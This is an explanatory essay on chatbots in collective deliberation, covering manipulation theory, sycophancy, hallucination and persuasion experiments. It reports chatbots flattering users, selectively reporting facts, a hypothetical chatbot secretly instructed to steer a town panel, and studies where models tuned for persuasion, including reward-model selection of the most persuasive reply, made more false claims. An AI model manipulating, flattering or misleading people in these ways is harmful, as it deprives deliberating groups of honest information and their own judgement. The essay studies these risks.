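# Manipulation, Groupthink and Hallucination in Chatbots Used for Collective Deliberation

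## Collective deliberation and the jobs chatbots do in it

Collective deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before reaching a decision or judgement as a group. Juries, company boards and town councils deliberate, as do citizens' assemblies, which are panels of residents chosen by lot to study a public question. Some of these groups now use chatbots, which are large language models that people converse with in ordinary language. A chatbot may prepare members for a discussion, run it, write up its results or, occasionally, take part as a member. Whether that helps depends a good deal on what deliberation is supposed to achieve.

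### What deliberation is for

Suppose a town panel of ten residents must decide whether to close a shopping street to cars. Helsinki put a similar question to residents and local businesses in 2023, when it asked what to do with three central streets that would stay free of cars over the summer, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. A pollster could record what the panel members already think, the members could vote on arrival, or the shopkeepers among them could bargain and accept the closure in return for free parking behind the station. None of these requires anyone to give reasons or listen to them. Deliberation starts when a shopkeeper explains why she expects to lose customers and a parent who wants the street closed has to answer her.

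The political theorists Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation minimally, as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They deliberately leave quality out of the definition, so a discussion that a chatbot has distorted is still deliberation, but bad deliberation. Good deliberation is defined by a separate set of ideals. Two of these have gone more or less unchallenged, that members respect one another and that nobody gets their way by threat or force. Others have changed. Theorists once called for equal influence, but many now call for an equal opportunity to influence, because a good argument ought to move people more than a bad one. Early writers, above all the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, made consensus the goal. Later ones want agreement where interests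 are compatible and, where they are not, a clear account of the conflict and a fair compromise. Voting still has a role, since most groups talk first and then vote on whatever they still dispute.

People value deliberation because it should improve judgements and produce decisions that the losing side can accept as fair. Judgements should improve because members pool what they know and challenge weak arguments. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, an essay by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, ties both aims to giving reasons, which is meant to produce a justifiable decision and express mutual respect. On that view, bargaining and voting alone fall short. The essay points out that nobody seriously proposed settling whether to go to war by trading votes. A process can achieve one aim without the other, so a chatbot can serve one while damaging the other. A traffic model might give the panel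 the right answer without any member understanding why it is right, and a courteous discussion in which everyone felt heard might rest on a false figure.

### The deliberative poll

In 1988 James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll to measure how deliberation changes opinion. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public on an issue, send participants balanced briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, and bring them together for a weekend. In small groups with trained moderators, participants work out questions for competing experts and politicians, who answer them in plenary sessions. At the end, participants answer the original poll questions again. (Fishkin and Luskin describe a third questionnaire, which participants fill in on arrival.) Nobody has to sign a joint statement. The result is the change from the first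 answers to the last, which Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.

Organisers have held more than 150 of these polls, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and the shifts in opinion can be large. In Sofia in 2007, the share of participants who thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, although the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69 per cent. Such figures alone do not show whether opinions improved or which part of the weekend changed them. Studies of how a chatbot affects a group face the same difficulty.

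### Why organisers want help

Collective deliberation needs staff to run it. Deliberative polls typically involve 200 to 500 participants, and facilitation becomes impractical beyond that, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026). Citizens' assemblies are smaller, usually 50 to 200 people. The OECD reports that the usual advice is to split participants into groups of six to eight, so an assembly of 200 needs between 25 and 33 facilitators at once. Open consultations have plenty of participants but too few people to read their submissions. France's national debate of 2019 drew 1.9 million online submissions. In Britain, where the government runs about 600 consultations a year, one that attracts 30,000 replies occupies 25 analysts for three months. Moving the discussion online does not remove the cost. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg,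 Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) observes that the main expense is usually the staff who recruit participants, run the exercise and interpret the results, rather than the software.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, describe a trade-off: "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They think language models can ease it because, at little cost for each extra participant, the models could prompt people to reflect, sort and summarise what they write, and keep the exchange civil. But they say the software must never make judgements or draw conclusions on the participants' behalf. They argue that the benefits of deliberation come from people doing it, so a system that persuaded people to agree would produce agreement without the civic learning that makes it valuable.

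Enríquez and colleagues welcome software that finds agreement among positions people have already written, but worry about software that writes the consensus itself. This distinction is hard to maintain because every summary involves choices about what to leave out. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would instead keep language models well away from formal decision procedures and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

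A shortage of facilitators may also not be the main obstacle. The OECD accepts that AI cannot fix the weak link between public participation and policy, and in its 2023 survey fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Some people may not want AI's help either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though they had not seen any AI output. The case for chatbots is strongest where the realistic alternative is no discussion, or 30,000 replies that nobody has time to read.

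### Five jobs

Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024 and sorted it by whether the model summarises opinions, aggregates them, predicts them on someone's behalf, or facilitates their exchange. Sorting by the chatbot's position relative to the panel gives five jobs: private adviser to one member, facilitator of the live discussion, mediator that writes a statement for the group, summariser of many comments, and synthetic participant.

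*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, is the best recent test of a private adviser. It had 1,173 Americans discuss one of three contested policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot built on Gemma 4, Google's open model. The chatbot was told to stay neutral and ask people what their view was, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a standard index of discourse quality, the chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups' and 0.27 higher than those of the groups that wrote alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups beat the median video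 group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the three conditions scored about the same where nobody held an opposing view. One weakness is that Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another Google model and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

The same experiment also provides evidence on steering, which is a measurable shift that a chatbot causes in a group's decision, whether or not anyone intended it. The chatbot's users changed their minds earlier. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of them had changed their rating of the policy, against 23 per cent of the writers and 17 per cent of the video watchers. By the end, however, the average change was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), and its direction did not differ either. This is decent evidence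 that this chatbot did not steer the groups, but Li and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to commercial chatbots, which companies design to answer questions.

Some chatbots openly facilitate discussions. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 Chileans together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, on a Stanford platform whose automated facilitator, Alice, divided up speaking time and encouraged quiet members to speak. Alice's role was closer to chairing than to conversation, but language models have since allowed automated facilitators to do more. In 2023 the Philippine news organisation Rappler ran a chatroom in which a model asked focus groups questions and follow-ups, summarised their replies and drafted policy ideas for the participants to vote on.

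A mediator can collect people's separate opinions and write one statement for the whole group without bringing them together. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, does this. Summarisers handle far more text and do not need the contributors to agree. The British government's Consult sorts consultation replies into themes. In 2025 officials tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where it sped up the analysts' review but had trouble spotting missing themes.

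Some chatbots serve as synthetic participants, speaking or voting in place of a real or imagined person. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has one on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a system that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, as an independent member with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that its vote would extend to strategic and financial decisions. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* records that SKAI, which runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, then attended its first meeting. Samruk-Kazyna's list of directors, *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI in 2026, alongside a member who joined that April.

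In 2026, summarisers are in public use, and at least one workplace uses a synthetic participant. Automated facilitators have run real public events, while the Habermas Machine and the reflective adviser are research systems. City governments offer residents chatbots, such as Bogotá's Chatico, but these mostly explain how to take part and do not coach residents on the issue. The OECD collected 50 cases from 22 countries and found that the most common uses were analysis of comments, virtual assistance and translation, while the use of AI agents for participation was still very limited. The sample came from desk research, so it does not show how common these uses are worldwide. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* adds that most adoption is still ad hoc or at the pilot stage.

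### How a chatbot is made

A large language model starts as a program for predicting text. Developers split a large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. The training text for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, contained about 500 billion words, which Sharoff equates to about 56,000 years of human reading. To write an answer, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

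Developers add preference training because prediction alone does not make a usable chatbot. Human or automated raters compare possible answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Since 2024 developers have also trained the leading models to do more computation on a problem before answering. That training can reward correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics, but a computer cannot check a claim about trade on a shopping street in the same way.

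Two weaknesses that matter to a panel follow from how chatbots are trained. Text prediction favours plausible output, so Sharoff treats hallucination as a natural by-product. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source it is supposed to report. Giving the model reference documents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model can override them. Preference training favours answers that raters like, and people often like to hear that they are right. This is one reason to expect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the evidence does not warrant it.

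### Ten people and one chatbot

On the panel, manipulation might be a private message that plays on the shopkeeper's fear of bankruptcy to win her vote and leaves out the sales figures that would have calmed her. Groupthink might begin with a summary that reports an emerging consensus after four people have spoken, so that a bus driver who knows the diversion is too narrow for buses keeps quiet. Hallucination might be a briefing that cites a successful trial closure in the next town when no trial took place there.

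A bad answer can harm a single user too, but the panel faces further problems. Its members disagree, so a chatbot that pleases the shopkeeper on this question fails the parent, and one user's satisfaction doesn't show that the group was served well. One answer also reaches everyone. If the facilitator opens by presenting the choice as safety against trade, all ten members start from that frame, and nobody has a view formed without it for comparison. Private advisers create the opposite problem, since no other member can see the conversation and object to it.

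Members who rely on the same chatbot can also share its errors. Suppose each of ten members has a 30 per cent chance of getting some fact wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong together is just under 5 per cent, and a majority will usually correct the others. If all ten take the fact from one chatbot answer with the same 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is 30 per cent, and no member can correct the rest. Members may not notice the difference. Enríquez and colleagues point to correlation neglect, the habit of treating sources that depend on each other as if they were independent, which makes people overconfident. A group could therefore mistake agreement among ten advisers built on one model for ten independent confirmations. Jason Burton, lead author of a paper by 28 scientists on language models and collective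 intelligence, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* that answers can also create a false sense of agreement by leaving out minority views.

Ten people can also catch errors that one person would miss. For example, someone on the panel may live in the next town and know that its high street has never been closed. This protects the group only if members keep some sources of their own and anyone who spots an error is willing to say so.

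## When influence becomes manipulation

Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so whether a chatbot does wrong by changing them depends on how it does so. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any change in a person's view that communication causes, whether by good means or bad. Philosophers call the good kind rational persuasion. On the panel deciding whether to close a shopping street to cars, the parent persuades the shopkeeper rationally by showing her accident figures that give her a reason to reconsider. Inventing the figures would be deception. If the shopkeeper's landlord threatens to end her lease unless she votes for closure, that is coercion, which leaves a reasonable person no real alternative.

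Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about its borders. Steering describes a result, whatever the method used to reach it. A chatbot can steer the panel with excellent arguments, and it can manipulate members without steering the panel, for instance by frightening one member into each camp, which leaves the result of the vote unchanged.

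### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers had written little about manipulation when Robert Noggle published *Manipulative Actions* (1996), even though people who would never steal from a friend often manipulate one. They have written a good deal since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) sorts most of their accounts into three groups.

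One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked, and hardly anything else, since people who give in to a guilt trip have usually thought about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition suits chatbots, because panel members cannot normally see a chatbot's instructions. But it excludes a teenager's nagging for a new phone, which most people would call manipulative even though the parent can see both the nagging and its purpose. Widening the definition to any influence that is not rational would include far too much. A health warning with a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may tell viewers nothing new and work entirely on their feelings, but few people would call it manipulation.

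Noggle treated manipulation as trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does by giving Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. On this account, a message can manipulate without containing a false sentence, for example by fixing the shopkeeper's attention on bankruptcy when her sales figures are healthy. Emotional blackmail is harder to explain this way. If a friend truthfully tells the shopkeeper that their friendship is over unless she votes for closure, she believes nothing false, and being upset fits the situation.

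Accounts of manipulation as pressure easily explain the friend's case. In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They class such cases, which fall between convincing and forcing, as manipulation. Iago is a counterexample, because he puts no pressure on Othello when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most writers on manipulative pressure would accept this, since they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

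Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure fits the examples but does not explain why one word should cover both. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful. A patient who takes a drug to keep their doctor's goodwill may have sensibly decided that the goodwill is worth it, in which case they are not acting against their better judgement.

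Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, such as concealment and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses, but denies that manipulation requires any fixed set of them. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. This is probably the best approach for a panel, because its members don't need to define manipulation to find out whether a chatbot concealed its instructions or left out the sales figures.

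Good results do not make manipulation acceptable either. A chatbot might frighten the panel into a closure that does prevent accidents. Most philosophers think manipulation can be justified when enough is at stake (the usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is), but most people still see something wrong with manipulating people for their own good. Manipulation in deliberation is also objectionable because the members disagree about which result is good, so whoever manipulates them for the sake of the result takes that decision away from them.

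### Can a system without clear intentions manipulate?

There is a short argument that chatbots cannot manipulate anyone:

1. Manipulating people requires an intention, such as the intention to lead them astray.
2. A chatbot has no such intentions.
3. So a chatbot cannot manipulate people.

Many accounts include something like the first premise. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's as the most significant account that defines manipulation in terms of the influencer. But the premise looks too strong even for humans. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children can be manipulative before they can make complicated plans. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get one's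 way and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. On Noggle's 1996 account and some other trickery accounts, manipulators try to induce mental states that they themselves regard as faulty, so someone who sincerely spreads a false rumour is not a manipulator. Applying these accounts to a chatbot requires knowing what it regards as a bad reason, and it is far from clear that a chatbot has such standards. Other philosophers use a test that depends on whether the reason is in fact bad, which people can check by reading the chatbot's messages.

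The second premise is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target, such as votes for a candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on features that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though nobody did. Preference training is similar, because raters may like an answer for bad reasons as well as good ones. An AI system instructed to influence people will plausibly find manipulative methods too. Whether the system then intends anything depends partly on what "intend" means.

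Philosophers can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and accept that chatbots never manipulate. Some prefer to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk more usefully defines manipulation as negligent influence, meaning influence exerted without regard for whether the method shows people reasons for what they are being led to do. On a related view, the negligent party is the designer, who took too little care to keep the system from manipulating.

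Tracing the fault to designers and operators lets a panel hold somebody responsible, but it does not account for distortion that would occur however careful everyone was. That distortion is steering, and it may damage the decision just as much. So even if both premises of the argument were true, the conclusion would not clear the people who built or instructed the chatbot, or give the panel a reason to trust the result.

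### Three cases on the panel

Suppose the council wants the street closed and secretly instructs the panel's chatbot to favour closure. The chatbot's own intentions hardly matter, because the council is using it to carry out the council's intentions. Members believe they are consulting a neutral source, so the influence is hidden and rests on a false belief. This is manipulation on both the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, even if every argument the chatbot gives is a good one. If the council instead labelled the chatbot "the case for closure" and provided another for the opposing side, the same arguments would be ordinary advocacy. Disclosure would not, however, prevent the chatbot from inventing figures or exploiting the shopkeeper's fear.

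In a second case, nobody has told the chatbot to favour a side, but it reports the facts selectively. When members ask what happened elsewhere, it describes a street where sales rose after closure and leaves out two where they fell. Every sentence is true, but members form a false belief about the evidence as a whole and focus on the wrong things. The answer therefore looks manipulative on an account that treats manipulation as trickery and judges it by objective standards. An account that requires the influencer to know better may not settle whether the answer is manipulative.

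Some selection is acceptable, because a briefing that left nothing out would be useless. Lawyers also select facts, and jurors know that they do. The complaint against the chatbot is that it presented a selection as an overview and left out facts that could have changed the answer. On Klenk's view, this was a mistake if someone tried to make the selection informative and manipulation if no one did.

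In the third case, the summariser takes no side, and its summary has no false or missing facts. It could write "six members support closure, though four have concerns" or "the panel is divided, with four members opposed", and either might be a fair report. If the first wording leads two of the four to give way, and the second would not have, the summariser has steered the panel. If hidden influence counted as manipulation even without intent, this case would count too. So would nearly every summary, because a summary has to put one point first, and the order can influence readers.

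Defenders of nudges, which are deliberate but gentle influences on people's choices, use this point to excuse deliberate framing. They argue that a surgeon must describe an operation in terms of either survival or death, and so may as well pick the description that leads the patient to choose well. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle Jones to deliberately bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The same distinction applies to summaries. If the wording has an effect that nobody foresaw, that is only steering. If the council tests both wordings, learns which one produces votes for closure and keeps it for that reason, it is manipulating the panel. A developer who knows of the effect and does nothing is at least reckless, which on Baron's view may be enough for manipulation.

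### Judging influence by comparison with a deliberative poll

These verdicts depend on knowing what the council intended or what the chatbot left out, and nobody can check that in each of millions of private conversations. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that needs only people's opinions before and after a conversation. It compares the changes in opinion that chatbots cause with those in Fishkin's deliberative polls, and counts similarity in the chatbots' favour.

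The standard is procedural, so people who disagree about taxes do not have to agree on which way a chatbot ought to move opinion about them, as long as they accept that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds. Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for accepting it. First, talking to people who disagree is not designed to favour one party. Second, participants hear from a balanced set of experts and learn about the issue, so their new opinions should be better informed. Third, they mostly change their minds for reasons they recognise and endorse, which leaves their autonomy intact.

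The study's 65 policy proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three of the polls were from a series called America in One Room and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. In the fourth, held by Meta's Community Forum, participants discussed how chatbots should behave. The proposals ranged from giving every adult $1,000 a month to having chatbots cite only peer-reviewed science and major news outlets.

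Then they recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models, all from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. This control mattered because half the topics concerned chatbots, and just using one might change what people think of them. Those who discussed their topic sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

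Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. Both figures count movement in either direction, so they include the ordinary variation when people answer a question twice. About 44 per cent of the participants said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared each proposal's average shift after a chatbot conversation with its average shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it here too. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it held within groups of participants who shared a party or a starting opinion. The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so discussing the topic seems to have moved people in the polls' direction.

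The results on disagreement were less encouraging. The standard deviation of opinion, a measure of how spread out people's answers are, rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the others, whereas the original polls had reduced it by 0.13. The increase from before to after the conversation was significant (p < 0.01), but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so answering twice, or chatting about anything at all, may have produced much of it. The researchers also measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, an analysis they had not registered in advance. The gap had shrunk by 0.31 points in the original polls but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations, at 0.03 points wider (p = 0.71).

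This matters more for the panel than the average does. If ten private advisers brought the average opinion to where a good discussion would have, but the shopkeeper and the parent started the meeting no closer together, the advisers would have done only part of what deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may agree with its user more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants never met a political opponent.

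The six models changed participants' opinions in much the same way, even though participants rated the models very differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most measures. A panel that asked its members whether they liked the chatbot would therefore learn little about how it was influencing their views.

Similar outcomes do not show similar reasoning. If a poll made people more favourable to new nuclear power stations because engineers had answered their questions about waste, a chatbot could produce the same shift with an invented statistic, and the comparison would not distinguish the two. The council's chatbot could also pass by luck, if the council secretly favoured closure and residents in a deliberative poll would have come round to closure anyway. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shift, so a chatbot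 that moved everyone three times as far as the polls did could score just as well.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may shape beliefs by quite different routes from deliberation. They claim only that a match with the polls is a reason to think well of the influence unless other evidence counts against it. They cite the control group as evidence that the content of the conversation changed people's beliefs. That rules out mere exposure to a chatbot as the cause, but it does not show that the content was honest. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and would investigate large mismatches one by one, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. They would worry most about a mismatch that benefited the company that made the model.

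This is a sensible warning system. A chatbot that consistently moved people in the opposite direction from the polls would deserve attention, and the test is cheap enough to repeat with each new model, though it will not replace reading the conversations. The standard is also narrow, because all the participants were American and experts chose what went into the polls' briefings. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other subjects because the relevant information had changed. A town discussing its own shopping street is unlikely to have a deliberative poll on the subject to compare with.

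### What developers ask of their models

Developers write rules about influence for their own chatbots. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and organised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

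*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the most relevant passage, in which OpenAI objects that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A mediator writing a statement for ten people constantly risks doing this. However, the passage is about what one user wants, and the ten users on a panel want different things. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

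Earlier versions of the Model Spec dealt with political influence explicitly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an earlier text, including a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views and a default of taking an objective point of view. That default was a user-level rule, which users may override. The "agenda" wording would apply to the council's chatbot but not to the summariser, which has no agenda.

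In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith admit that the line between manipulation and respectful influence is hard to draw, and offer a rule of thumb. It is a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects the person would be upset to discover. This is close to the hidden-influence account, but the second condition also helps with open pressure, because people often resent a guilt trip once they think about it. The test works well for the secret instruction and for deliberately selected facts, but it does not cover the summary, because it applies only to attempts to influence.

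Askell and Carlsmith also want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and to be right about that. By default, it should give balanced information on political questions and generally not volunteer political opinions, as is the norm for most professionals who deal with the public. They see no harm in relying on an AI as one relies on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. A panel has some difficulty meeting that condition because it may use a chatbot once, on one local question, and never learn whether the answers were right.

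Both documents set out what the companies want, and Anthropic warns in its own that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or group. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it simply by denying intent. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

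The conditions are demanding, though. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. An even-handed summary with unfortunate wording would hardly count as a manipulative technique. The council's secret instruction might, but the shopkeeper would still have to show that losing the vote significantly harmed her.

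## How far chatbots change people's views and by what means

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure people's opinions before and after a conversation, as *DeliberationBench* did, and compare the change with the change in a control group. The researchers tell the chatbot to argue for one side. A misleading argument scores the same as a fair one if it changes opinions by the same amount.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

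*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They had to exchange only two rounds of messages to get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 points toward its side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

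GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change GPT-4o had produced in people's views remained.

The researchers then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. The table gives the gain in persuasiveness from each change, in points on the 100-point scale. Post-training means everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including preference training.

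| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its March 2025 post-training instead of that of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The reward model was a separate model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a local pressure group could in principle have a persuasive chatbot without help from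 a large company. The same method added only 0.63 points to the effect of models their developers had already post-trained heavily.

Personalisation mattered much less than people had feared. Giving models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, or training them on details such as age, gender and ideology, added less than one point in every case. A private adviser would therefore gain little from having a file on a user. The comparison did not measure the value of responding to what the user says during the conversation, which any chatbot can do.

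Researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences, have a good reputation among campaigners, but both did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This association is between averages, and the interval around the underlying correlation was very wide (0.05 to 0.99), so it does not mean that adding a fact to a given message will move its reader by 0.3 points.

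Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of their claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. That version also made far more false claims than its less persuasive predecessor.

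The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum effect would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22 factual claims per conversation, too many for a panel member to check in nine minutes, and about 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate.

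### Newer models against advertisements and debaters

All those models date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later or comparable models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. On the immigration question, chatbots raised the share of people who took their side by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and about 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. However, the videos lasted no more than a minute, while a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time.

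In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the newer models on both issues, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. On the minimum wage, their effects ranged from 16.7 percentage points down to 10.7.

Chen and colleagues found that asking for facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations full of sources and numbers changed people's views no more than others did. Views changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as ring a representative. However, the researchers did not assign these styles at random, and a chatbot may only start urging action once someone is already changing their mind.

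A contest between AI and elite debaters has since provided evidence that facts are important to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the issues for about eight hours, and offered cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems used across the studies, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters to compete against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and take a minute and a half over each reply, as a debater does. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12.

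The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so it cannot show that the claims themselves made the difference. It still helps in judging how persuasive a chatbot would be in a live meeting, where a facilitator cannot write 300 words every time somebody speaks. A chatbot held to human pace would lose its advantage over a good human debater but would still be as persuasive.

People were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up (0.05). This gives less reason to expect that participants will resist a chatbot because they can tell when it is wrong.

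When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if a group votes on the day of its discussion, the effect will not yet have faded, and the decision may stand long after members have returned to their old views.

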